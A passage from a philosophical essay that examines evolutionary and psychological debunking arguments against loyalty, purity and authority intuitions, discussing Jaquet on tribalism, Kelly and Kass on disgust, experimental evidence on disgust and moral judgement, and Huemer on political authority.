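| Selection would also lead people to see special reasons to look after themselves, their partners and members of their group. | People who sacrificed themselves for complete strangers would have left fewer descendants. |
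| Selection would not lead people to care about strangers for their own sake. | Kindness to strangers pays only through its results, such as new trading partners or the absence of revenge. |
| People come to accept universal benevolence by reasoning. | The ability to reason was useful in general, and those who have it can also discover truths that are of no use to them. |
| So evolution undermines the partial principles and leaves universal benevolence standing. | If selection would have produced a feeling anyway, its strength is no evidence that it is correct. |

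The argument is compatible with parents having special duties. In a passage Crisp quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer allow that we might be justified in judging that we owe more to our own children, provided that the justification does not start from how strongly we feel this. They object only to a *non-derivative* reason for favouring our children, one that does not depend on another reason. A utilitarian could still tell parents to put their children first because children do better when particular adults are devoted to them, and could support loyalty to a country whenever it does more good than harm.

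The third and fourth steps are less secure than the first. Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality*, calls the claims about what evolution can and can't explain controversial, and notices that philosophers' opinions on which moral views are open to evolutionary explanation tend to line up suspiciously with the moral views they hold. (He also argues that if partiality falls, the conviction that suffering is bad must fall with it.)

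Crisp objects that other principles can escape in the same way. He argues that evolution would favour a moderate bias towards oneself and one's relatives, and that pure egoism is as far from that as pure impartiality is. An egoist may reply that arithmetic, like selfishness, was useful to our ancestors, and nobody doubts on that account that 7 + 5 = 12. A case can even be made that partiality to kin is self-evident. Sidgwick thought it was "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point to support for universal benevolence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base beneficence on people's roles and on reciprocity, which is a long way from Sidgwick's impersonal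 principle.

Accepting universal benevolence also doesn't by itself require rejecting loyalty. A woman who visits her own mother in hospital, and not the stranger in the next bed, need not think that her mother's comfort matters more from the point of view of the universe. She may think only that it is her job to provide it, and that the stranger's daughter has the same job for her own mother. This is consistent with Sidgwick's axiom about the equal importance of everyone's good. It conflicts with the second Sidgwickian intuition that Cosker-Rowland mentions, that a rational being is bound to aim at the good generally, only if that intuition leaves no room for other aims. Crisp finds it undeniable that we have *a* reason to produce more happiness when all else is equal, but he points out that partiality to friends and relatives may sometimes outweigh that reason. So someone who accepts every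 step in the table can still keep a good deal of loyalty, if she can find support for it other than the feeling.

### Jaquet on tribalism

The philosopher François Jaquet brings a second line of attack that doesn't require any view about Sidgwick. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, is concerned with *speciesism*, which he defines as discrimination based on species. If a nap is as good for Kate the cat as a bath is for Hugh the human, a speciesist still gives more weight to Hugh's bath. Many philosophers defend this on the strength of the intuition that humans matter more. Jaquet thinks this intuition is a case of *tribalism*, the tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders, and he argues as follows:

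1. Tribalism has a large influence on the belief that humans matter more than other animals.
2. Tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so any true moral beliefs it produced would be true by accident.
3. Tribalism has in fact produced many false beliefs, starting with racist ones.
4. Both the second and the third premise are evidence that tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
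5. So the belief that humans matter more is unjustified to the extent that it depends on tribalism.

The second premise belongs to the argument from origin and the third to the argument from track record. Jaquet doesn't argue that tribalism must mislead because it is ugly. He notes that the Nazis' experiments on prisoners were horrendous, yet justified some beliefs about hypothermia.

Jaquet's evidence for the first premise comes from social psychology. Following the philosopher Édouard Machery, he describes tribal thinking as a sequence in which people notice the salient groups around them, sort individuals by outward markers, and then treat the two sides differently and form beliefs that would justify doing so. Even random groups created by experimenters are enough to start it. Jaquet argues that our relations with animals follow the same sequence. Young children in many cultures believe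 that humans are not animals. In one of six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues, British participants received two sheets, one with typically English names and the other with typically French names. Each sheet also had a mixed list of words associated with animals ("pet", "wild") or people ("person", "citizen"). When asked to match each name with the most suitable word, participants chose animal words more often for French names than for English ones.

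Other researchers found that people feel more empathy for an abused animal when its species is more closely related to ours. People who score higher on speciesism also tend to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia.

Jaquet reports the direction of these findings but not their size, and each has other possible explanations. The experiment with names shows that British people associated the French with animals, but he needs the converse, that people regard animals much as they regard foreigners. People may feel more for a chimpanzee than for an alligator because a chimpanzee's suffering is easier to recognize. Speciesism could correlate with racism because both express a liking for hierarchy. A paper Jaquet cites, by Kristof Dhont and colleagues, connects the two prejudices through *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups ranking above others. In moral foundations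 theory, that would bring speciesism closer to authority than to loyalty.

The first premise is much easier to accept for loyalty to a nation or an ethnic group, because such loyalty plainly is a tendency to favour one's own. But calling a patriot's belief tribal may only restate that she favours her country, without explaining why she does. A debunker has to show that she would favour whichever group happened to be salient, and that nothing about her country in particular supports her belief.

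Jaquet thinks speciesism has another cause, which works together with tribalism. He has argued elsewhere that people who like animals and also eat them relieve their discomfort by deciding that animals matter less. A person's justified confidence that humans matter more is at most her actual confidence minus the parts that come from this discomfort and from tribalism. Someone who is 0.9 confident, with 0.2 coming from discomfort and 0.3 from tribalism, would be entitled to at most 0.4.

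This subtraction works only if the influences don't strengthen each other. Suppose either influence alone would raise her confidence from 0.4 to 0.5, and both together raise it to 0.9. Then removing either one lowers her confidence by 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 twice gives 0.1, but her confidence with neither influence would be 0.4. The sound procedure is to ask how confident she would be without any of the bad influences. This is hard to estimate for loyalty. A woman who thinks her country should help its own poor first may think so partly out of fellow feeling and partly because those people paid into the same insurance scheme, and she probably can't say how much each contributes.

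### Counting the errors

Jaquet offers the third premise to readers who don't accept the second, either because they think evolution pushes moral beliefs towards the truth or because they give more weight to present causes than to remote ones. This is an argument from track record, so it would work equally well if people learned to favour their group at school.

The argument does need agreement on which beliefs were mistakes. With racism this is easy, because nearly everyone who defends loyalty today will agree that a person's race doesn't make her matter less. Some of the evidence doesn't require moral agreement. In one study Jaquet cites, applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more invitations to interview than applicants with black-sounding names and equally good résumés. In another, covering twelve seasons of professional basketball in the United States, black and white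 referees were each more inclined to call fouls on players of the other race, and a wrong belief about who committed a foul is a mistake by anyone's standards.

The basketball study is better evidence of group loyalty because the bias went in both directions, whereas the résumé study's results could reflect a stereotype that employers of every race share. Both studies also concern matters of fact, and a bias in judging fouls may or may not extend to moral judgements about what we owe to whom. Jaquet concedes that false moral beliefs are harder to investigate, since few people will tell a researcher that they think black lives matter less.

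Patriotism is a harder case because people disagree about which patriotic judgements were errors. Singer gives the example of Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander in the American Civil War, whom many admired partly because he put loyalty to Virginia above his own stated doubts about slavery. Singer thinks this is a reason to question the admiration. An admirer who thinks a man should stand by his home state even when its cause is bad will not count this case as an error, and the critic can't persuade him by citing other errors. She can only point out that Lee's loyalty overrode his own moral doubt.

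A defender might say that we have already sorted good loyalties from bad ones, since most societies have turned against racial loyalty and kept patriotism. Singer's explanation is that strong racial feeling is a disadvantage in a multiracial society, whereas strong patriotic feeling is not. So societies might have kept patriotism because it is useful to them, whether or not it is right.

We also have to count any true moral beliefs that tribalism has produced, though Jaquet says it is unclear whether there are many. In a footnote, he considers an obvious candidate, the belief that we owe more to our friends and family than to strangers. He says this belief probably comes from kin altruism for family and reciprocal altruism for friends, because the function of tribalism is to help large numbers of people cooperate without knowing one another. He adds that kin and reciprocal altruism also evolved,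 so beliefs about friends and family may be unjustified too.

The first of these replies preserves tribalism's bad record by crediting the successes to something else. That may be correct, but it is a psychological claim that needs evidence. Singer, for one, describes concern for "our own" as expanding from relatives to neighbours and then to people of the same class or religion. If a single disposition is responsible for all of this, then a soldier's belief that he must not abandon his comrades belongs in the same record as a racist's beliefs, and the record looks better. Epistemologists call this difficulty the *generality problem*, and it arises whenever they judge a belief by the reliability of the process behind it. Any belief results from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow, and they may differ in reliability. The soldier is both favouring his own group, which has a terrible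 record, and standing by people who are relying on him, which has a much better one.

Jaquet's second reply belongs to the argument from origin. Evidence that family feeling evolved is not evidence that it has often led people into error, so someone who distrusts tribalism only because of its past errors has no reason yet to distrust friendship. She would need a separate list of errors caused by loyalty to friends and family, perhaps including nepotism, and would have to weigh them against everything that friends and relatives have rightly done for one another.

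Jaquet also answers the overreach objection, that all moral beliefs might seem to come from an evolved moral sense that often errs, as people's moral disagreements show. He says that the evidence for an evolved moral sense is much weaker than the evidence for evolved tribalism. Moral thinking may be a use of general intelligence, and he borrows the philosopher Michael Huemer's analogy that we can see the stars because we have eyes, even though seeing stars never helped anyone survive. He also thinks disagreement is no more common in moral philosophy than in other parts of philosophy. A defender of loyalty can make some use of this reply, because if people can work out by general intelligence that stealing is wrong, perhaps they can also work out that betrayal is. The debunker then has to show that this particular belief comes from tribalism instead.

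### What a loyalty can rest on

Both arguments are strongest against loyalties based only on group membership. Crisp defended egoism's standing in 2006 but has since become more doubtful of it, for a reason that also applies to groups. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that I do better in one and another innocent person does better in the other. Crisp now feels inclined to debunk the thought that I should prefer the first, because it rests only on which person is me. "She is one of us" seems an equally weak reason to favor her if it means only that she and I belong to the same group.

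Loyalty usually means more than favoring members of one's own group. In a later paper, *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, Jaquet (2023) considers why some ties might generate special duties and others not. He suggests that we have duties to relatives because we have personal relationships with them, which we would damage or destroy if we treated them as strangers. We might have duties to compatriots because of a political relationship. But members of the same race have no relationship of this kind. If white people stop giving any preference to white people, they damage no such relationship, and Jaquet says the same about members of the same species.

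This test is useful, but passing it is not enough. The members of a criminal gang have close personal relationships, and one of them would certainly damage those by going to the police, but he should probably go anyway. The test only shows whether a relationship *could* support a duty, so we then have to look at what the relationship consists of. The friend who nursed me through an illness has a claim on my gratitude. A climber on my rope depends on me, as Singer's hunter depends on the partner beside him. A colleague who accepted a job because I promised to stay with the firm is entitled to hold me to that promise. These obligations would hold even if the friend, the climber and the colleague were foreigners, so they are hard to dismiss as bias towards my own group.

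The test supports a narrower national loyalty than patriots often feel. Citizens obey the same laws, pay for the same hospitals and can vote each other into a war. This relationship may well justify a government in looking after its own pensioners first. But a foreign nurse who has worked and paid taxes in the country for twenty years shares most of that relationship, while a descendant of emigrants who has never set foot there shares none of it, even if he has a surname and religion common there. Someone who feels closer to the descendant than to the nurse is responding to tribal markers, not to a relationship she could cite to outsiders as a reason.

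The argument from origin still applies to loyalty when loyalty is grounded in gratitude, dependence or promises. Singer himself traces much of our sense of fairness and obligation to animals that groomed each other and shunned those that failed to return the favour, and he mentions loyalty among the results. If every evolved intuition is suspect, so is the intuition that we should repay a kindness, and it will need to be justified by its consequences. The argument from past error threatens this intuition much less, because nobody has compiled a record of mistakes caused by gratitude to compare with the record of racism.

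The case against the diplomat depends on what she promised. If she swore to keep her government's secrets, anyone who thinks promises bind even when breaking them does no harm can condemn her without appealing to national loyalty, and would have to condemn a foreign consultant who broke the same oath. But suppose an ordinary citizen finds the papers on a train and sells them to the rival government, which already has a copy. He has made no promise, nobody was relying on him, and his neighbours are no worse off. If his act still seems a betrayal, there is little to support that intuition except his membership of the nation.

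## Purity: whether disgust can be evidence that something is wrong

People who condemn a traitor can often point to a promise he broke or to someone who was relying on him. The man who cooked and ate his own amputated toe broke no promise and left nobody worse off. People who think he did wrong may have little basis for that view except their disgust, so it matters a good deal whether disgust is evidence of wrongdoing.

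### Kelly's disgust scepticism

Daniel Kelly argues in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* that disgust is not evidence that something is wrong. His position, which he calls disgust scepticism, is that feelings of disgust have no moral authority, that appeals to them are morally empty even when they work as rhetoric, and that people should keep disgust out of moral deliberation and public institutions as far as they can. He bases this on how disgust in particular works. He doubts that anyone can debunk all of morality at once, and he doesn't think an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief.

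According to Kelly's *entanglement thesis*, disgust combines a mechanism that evolved to protect the gut from poisons with another that evolved to protect the whole body from parasites and infectious disease. According to his *co-opt thesis*, evolution later put this system to social use. Because what disgusts people depends partly on the people around them, disgust could give a group's norms emotional force and mark the boundary between its members and outsiders. The co-opt thesis thus connects purity with rival groups, which moral foundations theory does not do when it traces purity to avoiding infection.

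Kelly thinks that disgust kept its old properties when it acquired a role in moral judgement, including a bias towards false alarms. In an invented example, a forager has 100 pieces of meat, of which 10 are spoiled. Eating a spoiled piece makes him ill, which is as bad for him as losing 30 meals, while throwing away a sound piece loses him one. If he is fussy, he rejects all 10 spoiled pieces along with 40 sound ones and loses 40 meals. If he is more discerning, he rejects 8 spoiled pieces and only 5 sound ones, but he eats the other 2 spoiled pieces and loses the equivalent of 65 meals. So he does better to be fussy, although four out of five of his rejections are mistakes. If people react to unfamiliar customs in the same way, most of the customs they condemn will be innocent, and the harm will fall on the people they condemn.

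Disgust also spreads by contact, so soup that has had a dead mouse in it is still disgusting after the mouse is taken out. This is a sensible attitude to germs, but Kelly thinks that in social life it leads to irrational worries about moral taint and spiritual pollution, as when people feel that one member's marriage has stained a whole family. He adds that disgust seems to make people less sensitive to what others intended, and makes it easier to dehumanize them. This is an argument from mismatch, but unlike Greene's it doesn't depend on whether a problem is new, because disgust may have been a mistaken response to people for as long as they have felt it toward each other.

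Kelly puts the argument in a general form:

1. If a psychological mechanism turns out to be problematic in a relevant way, and we can tell which intuitions and judgements it influences, then we should discount those intuitions and be suspicious of those judgements, as far as we can.
2. Disgust is problematic in a relevant way, and we can tell which intuitions and judgements it influences.
3. So we should discount those intuitions and be suspicious of those judgements, as far as we can.

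Kelly allows that a judgement accompanied by disgust may be justified, but he thinks the disgust itself never justifies it.

He admits that "problematic" is the most crucial and the most slippery notion in the argument. He doesn't know how to define it and suspects that nobody will find a general recipe, so each mechanism needs its own assessment. He offers examples instead. Our eyes mislead us about certain drawings. Untrained people expect an object dropped from an aeroplane to land directly below the point of release, so bombardiers have to learn to ignore their intuition. People tend to read a deep "essence" into differences of skin colour.

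In the first two of these examples, we can check the intuition against a ruler or a falling object. We have no comparable check on disgust, so it is less clear what it means to call disgust problematic. Disgust can give many false alarms and still be evidence. The fussy forager's disgust raises the chance that a piece of meat is spoiled from 10 per cent to 20, which makes it weak evidence. Kelly needs the stronger claim that people are hardly more likely to feel disgust at wrong practices than at innocent ones. He makes this claim when he says that disgust is not "even a vaguely reliable indicator of moral wrongness". His best support is that what disgusts people varies so much between individuals and cultures. If one society finds a practice revolting and another sees nothing wrong with it, the first can't settle the matter by reporting its revulsion. But variation shows only that somebody's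 disgust is unreliable, and a defender will reply that some people have learned to be disgusted by the right things.

Kelly considers an extreme case of this reply, a woman whose disgust is so perfectly tuned that she feels it only at wrong practices, and at all of them. He argues that her judgements are still justified by whatever standard we used to call her perfectly tuned, and not by her disgust. He is right that her disgust doesn't make the practices wrong, but it could still be evidence that they are. A smoke alarm doesn't cause fires, and we need another way of detecting fires to test it, but once it has passed, hearing it is an excellent reason to leave the building. Similarly, if the woman's disgust had matched an independent standard in many cases, it would give us a reason to be wary in the next one. So people who want to rely on disgust need to show that it has been reliable.

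### Despised groups and inarticulate wisdom

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote about disgust and the law in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), thinks disgust has a terrible record as evidence that something is wrong. She points to the way people have used it against groups they despise. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats, and caste rules in India treated the touch of some people as polluting. Nearly everyone who defends purity today will agree that these judgements were mistakes.

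It is less clear that disgust produced these beliefs. The propagandists already hated Jews and may have chosen disgusting images because they would stir up an audience. If so, disgust helped to spread a belief that came from somewhere else. A fair record would also include the times when disgust kept people away from something that really was wrong, and nobody seems to have counted those. However, the argument for keeping disgust out of the law doesn't depend on that count. A lawmaker who relies on disgust is using a feeling that people have repeatedly turned against innocent groups, and the members of those groups can't rebut it because it contains no claim about them that they could disprove.

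Leon Kass, a bioethicist and opponent of human cloning, draws the opposite lesson from the difficulty of arguing with disgust. "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997) argues that repugnance can express a wisdom that people are unable to put into words. Native speakers can similarly hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and nobody concludes from this that there is no rule. Railton's view that emotional intuitions can express a lifetime of experience lends some support to Kass's idea. Kass can also point out that people cannot give further reasons for some other moral beliefs, such as Kahane's example that pain is bad, and few think less of that belief as a result.

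But speakers learn their grammar from many examples, and other people correct their mistakes. A defender of repugnance has to explain how experience could have informed it. That is possible for incest and the treatment of the dead, because every society has long experience of both. It is much harder for human cloning, because nobody had any experience of human clones. So even if there is wisdom in repugnance, we should expect the least of it in our reactions to new technologies, which Kass wanted to use it against.

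*Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse* (Kelly 2016) counts the philosophers Victor Kumar and Alexandra Plakias, along with Kass, among those who defend disgust with qualifications. Kumar and Plakias look for cases in which disgust is a fitting moral response. Many people are disgusted by cheating and hypocrisy as well as by strange meals and sexual practices. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May 2019) cites Kumar's work for the view that learning can tune disgust to things like cheating and hypocrisy, so that it is not unreliable in general.

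*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) notes that fear protects people from obvious dangers, such as a predator, while disgust protects them from hidden ones, such as food that looks appetizing but is poisonous. This helps to explain why hypocrisy might be a suitable object of disgust. A politician who campaigns against corruption while taking bribes is dangerous in a similar way, because he looks trustworthy. Disgust makes people want to keep their distance, which is also a reasonable response to him.

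This is probably the best case for treating disgust as evidence, but it gives little support to purity intuitions. The politician deceives people and takes money to betray their interests, so we can explain what he did wrong without mentioning disgust. Nobody has a similar explanation ready for the man who ate his toe. If people learn to feel disgust at hypocrisy, that disgust may be well tuned because they often find out how hypocrites have harmed them. It is hard to see what anyone could find out about a harmless meal that would correct mistaken disgust at it.

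### Whether disgust changes moral judgement

Kelly and Kass both assume that disgust influences what people condemn. Psychologists have tested this, and Landy and Goodwin (2015) review most of the evidence up to 2014 in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*. They separate three claims: that wrongdoing causes disgust, that disgust makes people judge a wrong more harshly, and that disgust makes people condemn something they would otherwise think innocent. Only the last two would help a debunker, since a verdict reached before the disgust isn't based on it.

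To test whether disgust affects moral judgement, experimenters have to induce it with something unrelated to the act being judged. In the earliest published experiment, from 2005, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust on reading an ordinary word, "take" or "often". Participants rated misdeeds as more immoral when the description contained their word. In 2008, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues used a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a written memory of something disgusting, and a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a revolting public toilet. The spray led participants in general to judge various wrongs more harshly, while the other three methods did so only for those who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

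Landy and Goodwin collected 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. They measured the effect by *d*, the difference between the disgusted and comparison groups' average ratings, in standard deviations.

| Experiments averaged | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| The 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| The 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
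| The published ones, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| 13 on acts that are not moral matters | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

An effect of 0.11 is very small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant will be harsher than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53 times in 100, when chance would give 50. Small published experiments reported suspiciously large effects, which suggests that researchers who found no effect often didn't publish their results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect vanished. They also think 0.11 is more likely to be too high than too low. Some of the harshness may not come from disgust, because people who have to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and people who watch the film may disapprove of the addict.

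The figure for non-moral acts is larger, but Landy and Goodwin treat it cautiously because it comes from only 13 experiments with the same weaknesses. More important for purity, they found no sign that induced disgust affects judgements of purity violations more than judgements of other wrongs. Individual experimenters had reported such a difference, and we would expect one if disgust were the basis of purity judgements in particular.

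Experiments with tastes and smells showed a clearer effect. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported one of the largest effects in 2011. They gave 57 people a drink of water, berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive. Those who drank the bitters judged six misdeeds much more harshly than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09) or punch (*d* = 1.22). The misdeeds included shoplifting, taking bribes and eating a dead pet dog. The effect looked larger among conservatives, but only 19 participants were conservative.

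Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies, using the same six stories and much the same drinks. Their estimates were smaller than the original ones, some were in the opposite direction, and every 95 per cent interval included zero, among liberals and conservatives as well as overall. In one of their analyses, people who drank the bitters judged more harshly than those who drank water, but not more harshly than those who drank punch, which we would not expect if disgust were responsible. The earlier finding that people who notice their bodily sensations are more susceptible has not held up well either. Donnellan, Ebersole and colleagues tested it in two samples totalling 1,412 people, and report in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* that disgust had no direct effect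 and that sensitivity to bodily states made no difference.

A more recent review seems to disagree. Salvo and colleagues averaged 61 studies that manipulated or measured passing feelings of disgust and found a moderate effect of 0.30. But they left out unpublished studies, in which Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. They also counted a wide range of outcomes, including attitudes to other groups and willingness to trust people, and the results varied greatly between studies. The effect was large (0.68) where people felt disgust at others and then judged others, but about zero (−0.03) where the disgust had no particular target. Only eight studies were of the second kind, but they come closest to testing whether the feeling alone changes moral judgement. In studies of disgust at other people, it is hard to tell the disgust from disapproval.

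People who are easily disgusted tend to be stricter moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between general sensitivity to disgust and moral condemnation, which would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in condemnation. The correlation can't show which causes which. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice disgusting things more often, since other people's body odour and uncollected dog mess usually result from someone breaking a rule. Conservatism could also make people both more easily disgusted and more punitive.

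### Where this leaves the debunker

Kelly concludes that we should be suspicious of the judgements in question, and his general argument requires only that disgust influence them. But how suspicious we should be depends on how large the influence is. Kumar and May imagine a control group that gives an act an average wrongness rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 100, and a disgusted group that gives it 15. Even this difference wouldn't lead most people to judge an innocent act wrong. Kumar and May conclude that disgust unrelated to the act is a bad basis for a moral belief, but that few moral beliefs are based mainly on it. Disgust at the act itself may have more influence, but it may also carry relevant information. They argue that debunkers of other large classes of moral belief face a similar dilemma.

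The same results are awkward for Kass. If people are disgusted by the toe-eater because they have already judged that he did wrong, their disgust is not further evidence that he did, and any wisdom would lie in the judgement. Salvo and colleagues do find that wrongdoing causes disgust, with an average effect of 0.55, although psychologists dispute whether people who call a swindler "disgusting" feel real disgust or only anger.

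There are two reasons not to conclude too much from these experiments. First, a participant who has just swallowed something bitter may know why she feels sick and discount the feeling when she judges a stranger's conduct, but she has no such reason to discount the disgust she feels at the conduct itself. Second, the experiments measure what disgust does in a few minutes, whereas people learn most of their purity rules over a childhood. Salvo and colleagues mention that disgust is easy to induce and hard to unlearn, which would make it a good tool for teaching rules. A man whose parents pulled a face whenever anyone mentioned a certain practice may go on condemning it long after it has stopped disgusting him. A debunker could still blame disgust for his judgment, but she would need to know about his upbringing, which an experiment with a bitter drink can't reveal.

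### Julie and Mark

Another line of research seemed to show that purity judgements rest only on feeling. Haidt and two colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling abroad. They use contraception, and their relationship isn't harmed. An interviewer asked people whether this was wrong and then challenged each reason they gave. Stanley (2019) reports that 20 per cent said at first that what the siblings did was OK, and only 32 per cent said so after failing to justify their objections. Haidt calls it *moral dumbfounding* when people keep their verdict after running out of reasons. In many discussions, dumbfounding became the main illustration of his claim that people reason like lawyers.

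The study is influential, but Haidt and his colleagues never published it in full. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, tried to reproduce the effect and, according to Stephen Butterfill's notes on *Moral Dumbfounding*, reported that they could not. Their explanation is that most participants didn't accept that what the siblings did was harmless, even though the story stipulates that nobody comes to harm. The interviewer may therefore have treated the participants' best reason as already ruled out by the story.

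People can also believe the story and still object. Kumar and May adopt Railton's idea that people's feelings respond to the harm that incest regularly does, which Julie and Mark avoided only by luck. We judge drunk drivers in the same way, since a man who drives home drunk does wrong even if he hits nobody. Someone who feels that the siblings were wrong to take the risk, but can't explain this when questioned, will look dumbfounded even though her objection is a good one.

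Two other findings fit this reading, though neither proves it. Haidt and Bjorklund gave people a mental task during the interview, and found that they were more often dumbfounded but no more likely to change their verdict. Distraction also makes it harder for people to recall reasons they really have, so such results may not support Haidt's conclusion that the verdict never depended on reasoning. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people are less often dumbfounded when justifying a judgement about the offender's character than when justifying one about the act. Perhaps some people who say that the toe-eater did wrong mean that there must be something wrong with him. That can be a sensible guess about a stranger, but it isn't a reason to think that eating the toe was wrong.

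Haidt could reply that people invent the harm. A woman who finds the siblings' incest revolting may look for an objection and come to believe sincerely that it caused psychological damage. Surveys can't easily rule this out, because people would report much the same belief whether it caused their verdict or followed from it. Some other studies compare harm and disgust as predictors of people's verdicts. Landy and Goodwin describe one in which participants read about people who had to choose between committing incest and letting a serious harm happen. The participants' verdicts were more closely related to which choice they thought would do less harm than to whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. In another study, people judged a dinner guest who spits into his napkin. Their verdicts were better predicted by whether they thought he had affected someone badly than by how disgusting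 they found him. Both results are evidence against the view that people judge by disgust alone, but both are correlations.

### What purity beliefs rest on

To judge whether purity beliefs are justified, a critic therefore has to ask what each one is based on. If a belief is based on perceived harm, its evolutionary origins have little bearing on whether it is justified. Psychologists who doubt that purity is a separate domain of morality think that most purity judgements are based on perceived harm. Someone who condemns a sexual practice because she thinks it damages children has made a claim that researchers can investigate, and if they find no damage, she should drop the objection. If she instead keeps citing new harms, they are probably not her real reason. Kahane's worry about rationalization does then apply, because something else is shaping the reasons she gives.

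Some purity beliefs rest on religious doctrine rather than disgust. A Jew who avoids pork because God forbade it has inferred the rule from a principle, so his belief isn't a moral intuition in the sense used in the debunking debate. He may feel no disgust at pork. A critic has to argue with him about whether God exists and commanded this. She might claim that the command itself came from ancient people's disgust, perhaps in places where disease was common, but she would need historical evidence. A believer can accept much of that account and still hold that God works through such causes.

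Some defenders of purity appeal to dignity, the idea that certain ways of treating a human body are degrading even if nobody suffers. Dignity explains our judgements in some cases where disgust is misleading. Surgery and washing corpses disgust many people, but we admire those who do such work because they treat the body with respect. An official who stores the remains of unknown migrants in clean, numbered boxes because burying them costs too much may be doing wrong even if this disgusts nobody. A person with no sense of disgust could understand both judgements, so Kelly's argument doesn't apply to them.

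The appeal to dignity is less convincing when a man does something to his own body. If "degrading" means only that other people find the sight of it disgusting, the defender is appealing to disgust again. She needs to say what the man who ate his toe failed to respect. She might say that his body isn't merely his property, but then she would have to explain why he may donate a kidney or leave his corpse to a medical school. Perhaps she can point to the purpose of those gifts. But plenty of people think it permissible to have a toe removed and throw it away, which serves no purpose either, and it is hard to name a relevant difference between throwing the toe away and eating it, apart from the disgust.

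## Authority: whether the felt duty to obey can be trusted

People who condemn the son for calling his father an old fool and walking off when told to sit down tend to think that a father's word should count for something even when he is being unreasonable. Their reaction has little to do with disgust. Many people feel much the same about the law, and think citizens ought to obey even a foolish law simply because it is the law. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that this feeling about the law is an illusion.

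### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Political Authority*, starts by noting that people judge governments and private individuals differently. Suppose a man locks burglars in his cellar, then bills his neighbours for the service and threatens to lock up anyone who doesn't pay. Nearly everyone would condemn him, yet they accept it when governments imprison people and collect taxes. They excuse the government because they think it has *political authority*, a right to coerce that comes with a duty on citizens to obey.

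On the usual conception, a state's authority covers its citizens in general and is specific to them. It is also *content-independent*, which means that people should obey the law because it is the law, and so should obey even bad laws, at least within limits. It extends to a wide range of activities, and no other person or body has higher authority. Huemer argues that no theory can justify all this. He argues that the social contract fails, for example, because citizens can't opt out without giving up things they have a right to.

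Most people, including most political philosophers, believe in authority anyway. In his essay *The Psychology of Authority*, which restates a chapter of the book, Huemer grants that this is at least some evidence that he is wrong. He turns to psychology to remove it:

1. Most people feel that governments may command and that citizens must obey.
2. Several mechanisms would make people feel this about any government with enough power, whether or not it had a right to rule.
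3. These mechanisms are not rational and are unlikely to track moral truth.
4. So the feeling is little evidence that any government has authority, however many people share it.

Someone who thinks the social contract theory succeeds can accept all four steps and still believe in authority. Huemer therefore has to show both that the theories of authority fail and that the felt duty to obey is unreliable.

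| Mechanism | How it would produce the feeling | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to orders | People feel they "have to" do what an authority figure insists on | Psychological |
| Sympathy with the powerful | People at the mercy of someone dangerous come to take his side | Evolutionary |
| Cognitive dissonance | People who obey out of fear or habit prefer to think they obey out of duty | Psychological |
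| Conformity and status quo bias | People believe what those around them believe, and assume that their own society's ways are right | Psychological |
| Political aesthetics | Statues, uniforms, oaths and raised judges' benches create a sense of authority | Psychological |

Huemer models sympathy with the powerful on *Stockholm syndrome*, which takes its name from a bank robbery in 1973. The hostages grew attached to the robbers over several days, and one thought a robber kind for threatening only to shoot him in the leg. Huemer suggests that people who crossed a chief or warlord usually suffered for it, so selection favoured those who came to share the chief's point of view. (Some anthropologists doubt that early human bands had such chiefs.)

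This is the most speculative part of Huemer's case. He says Stockholm syndrome is most likely when captives face a serious threat, can't escape, see signs of mercy and have no contact with the outside world, but the last of these hardly applies to citizens with a free press. In a passage of the book reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he treats patriotism as an attachment of this kind and says that power has "a self-legitimizing tendency". The essay is more cautious and claims only that people tend to take the government's side. But Huemer doesn't need the evolutionary story, because a habit of obedience learned at school would be just as poor a guide to who has the right to rule.

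The second step is too strong. A shopkeeper may pay protection money to a gang for twenty years without ever thinking the gang has a right to it, and people under foreign occupation often obey for years while regarding the occupiers as criminals. So power alone doesn't produce the belief. Huemer can answer that the gang lacks ceremony and general acceptance. But it also lacks courts, elections and hospitals, and a defender of authority will say that people are responding to those. History gives Huemer some support, since for centuries people accepted the right of hereditary kings to rule, though they had no elections and few public services, and hardly anyone now thinks that birth confers such a right.

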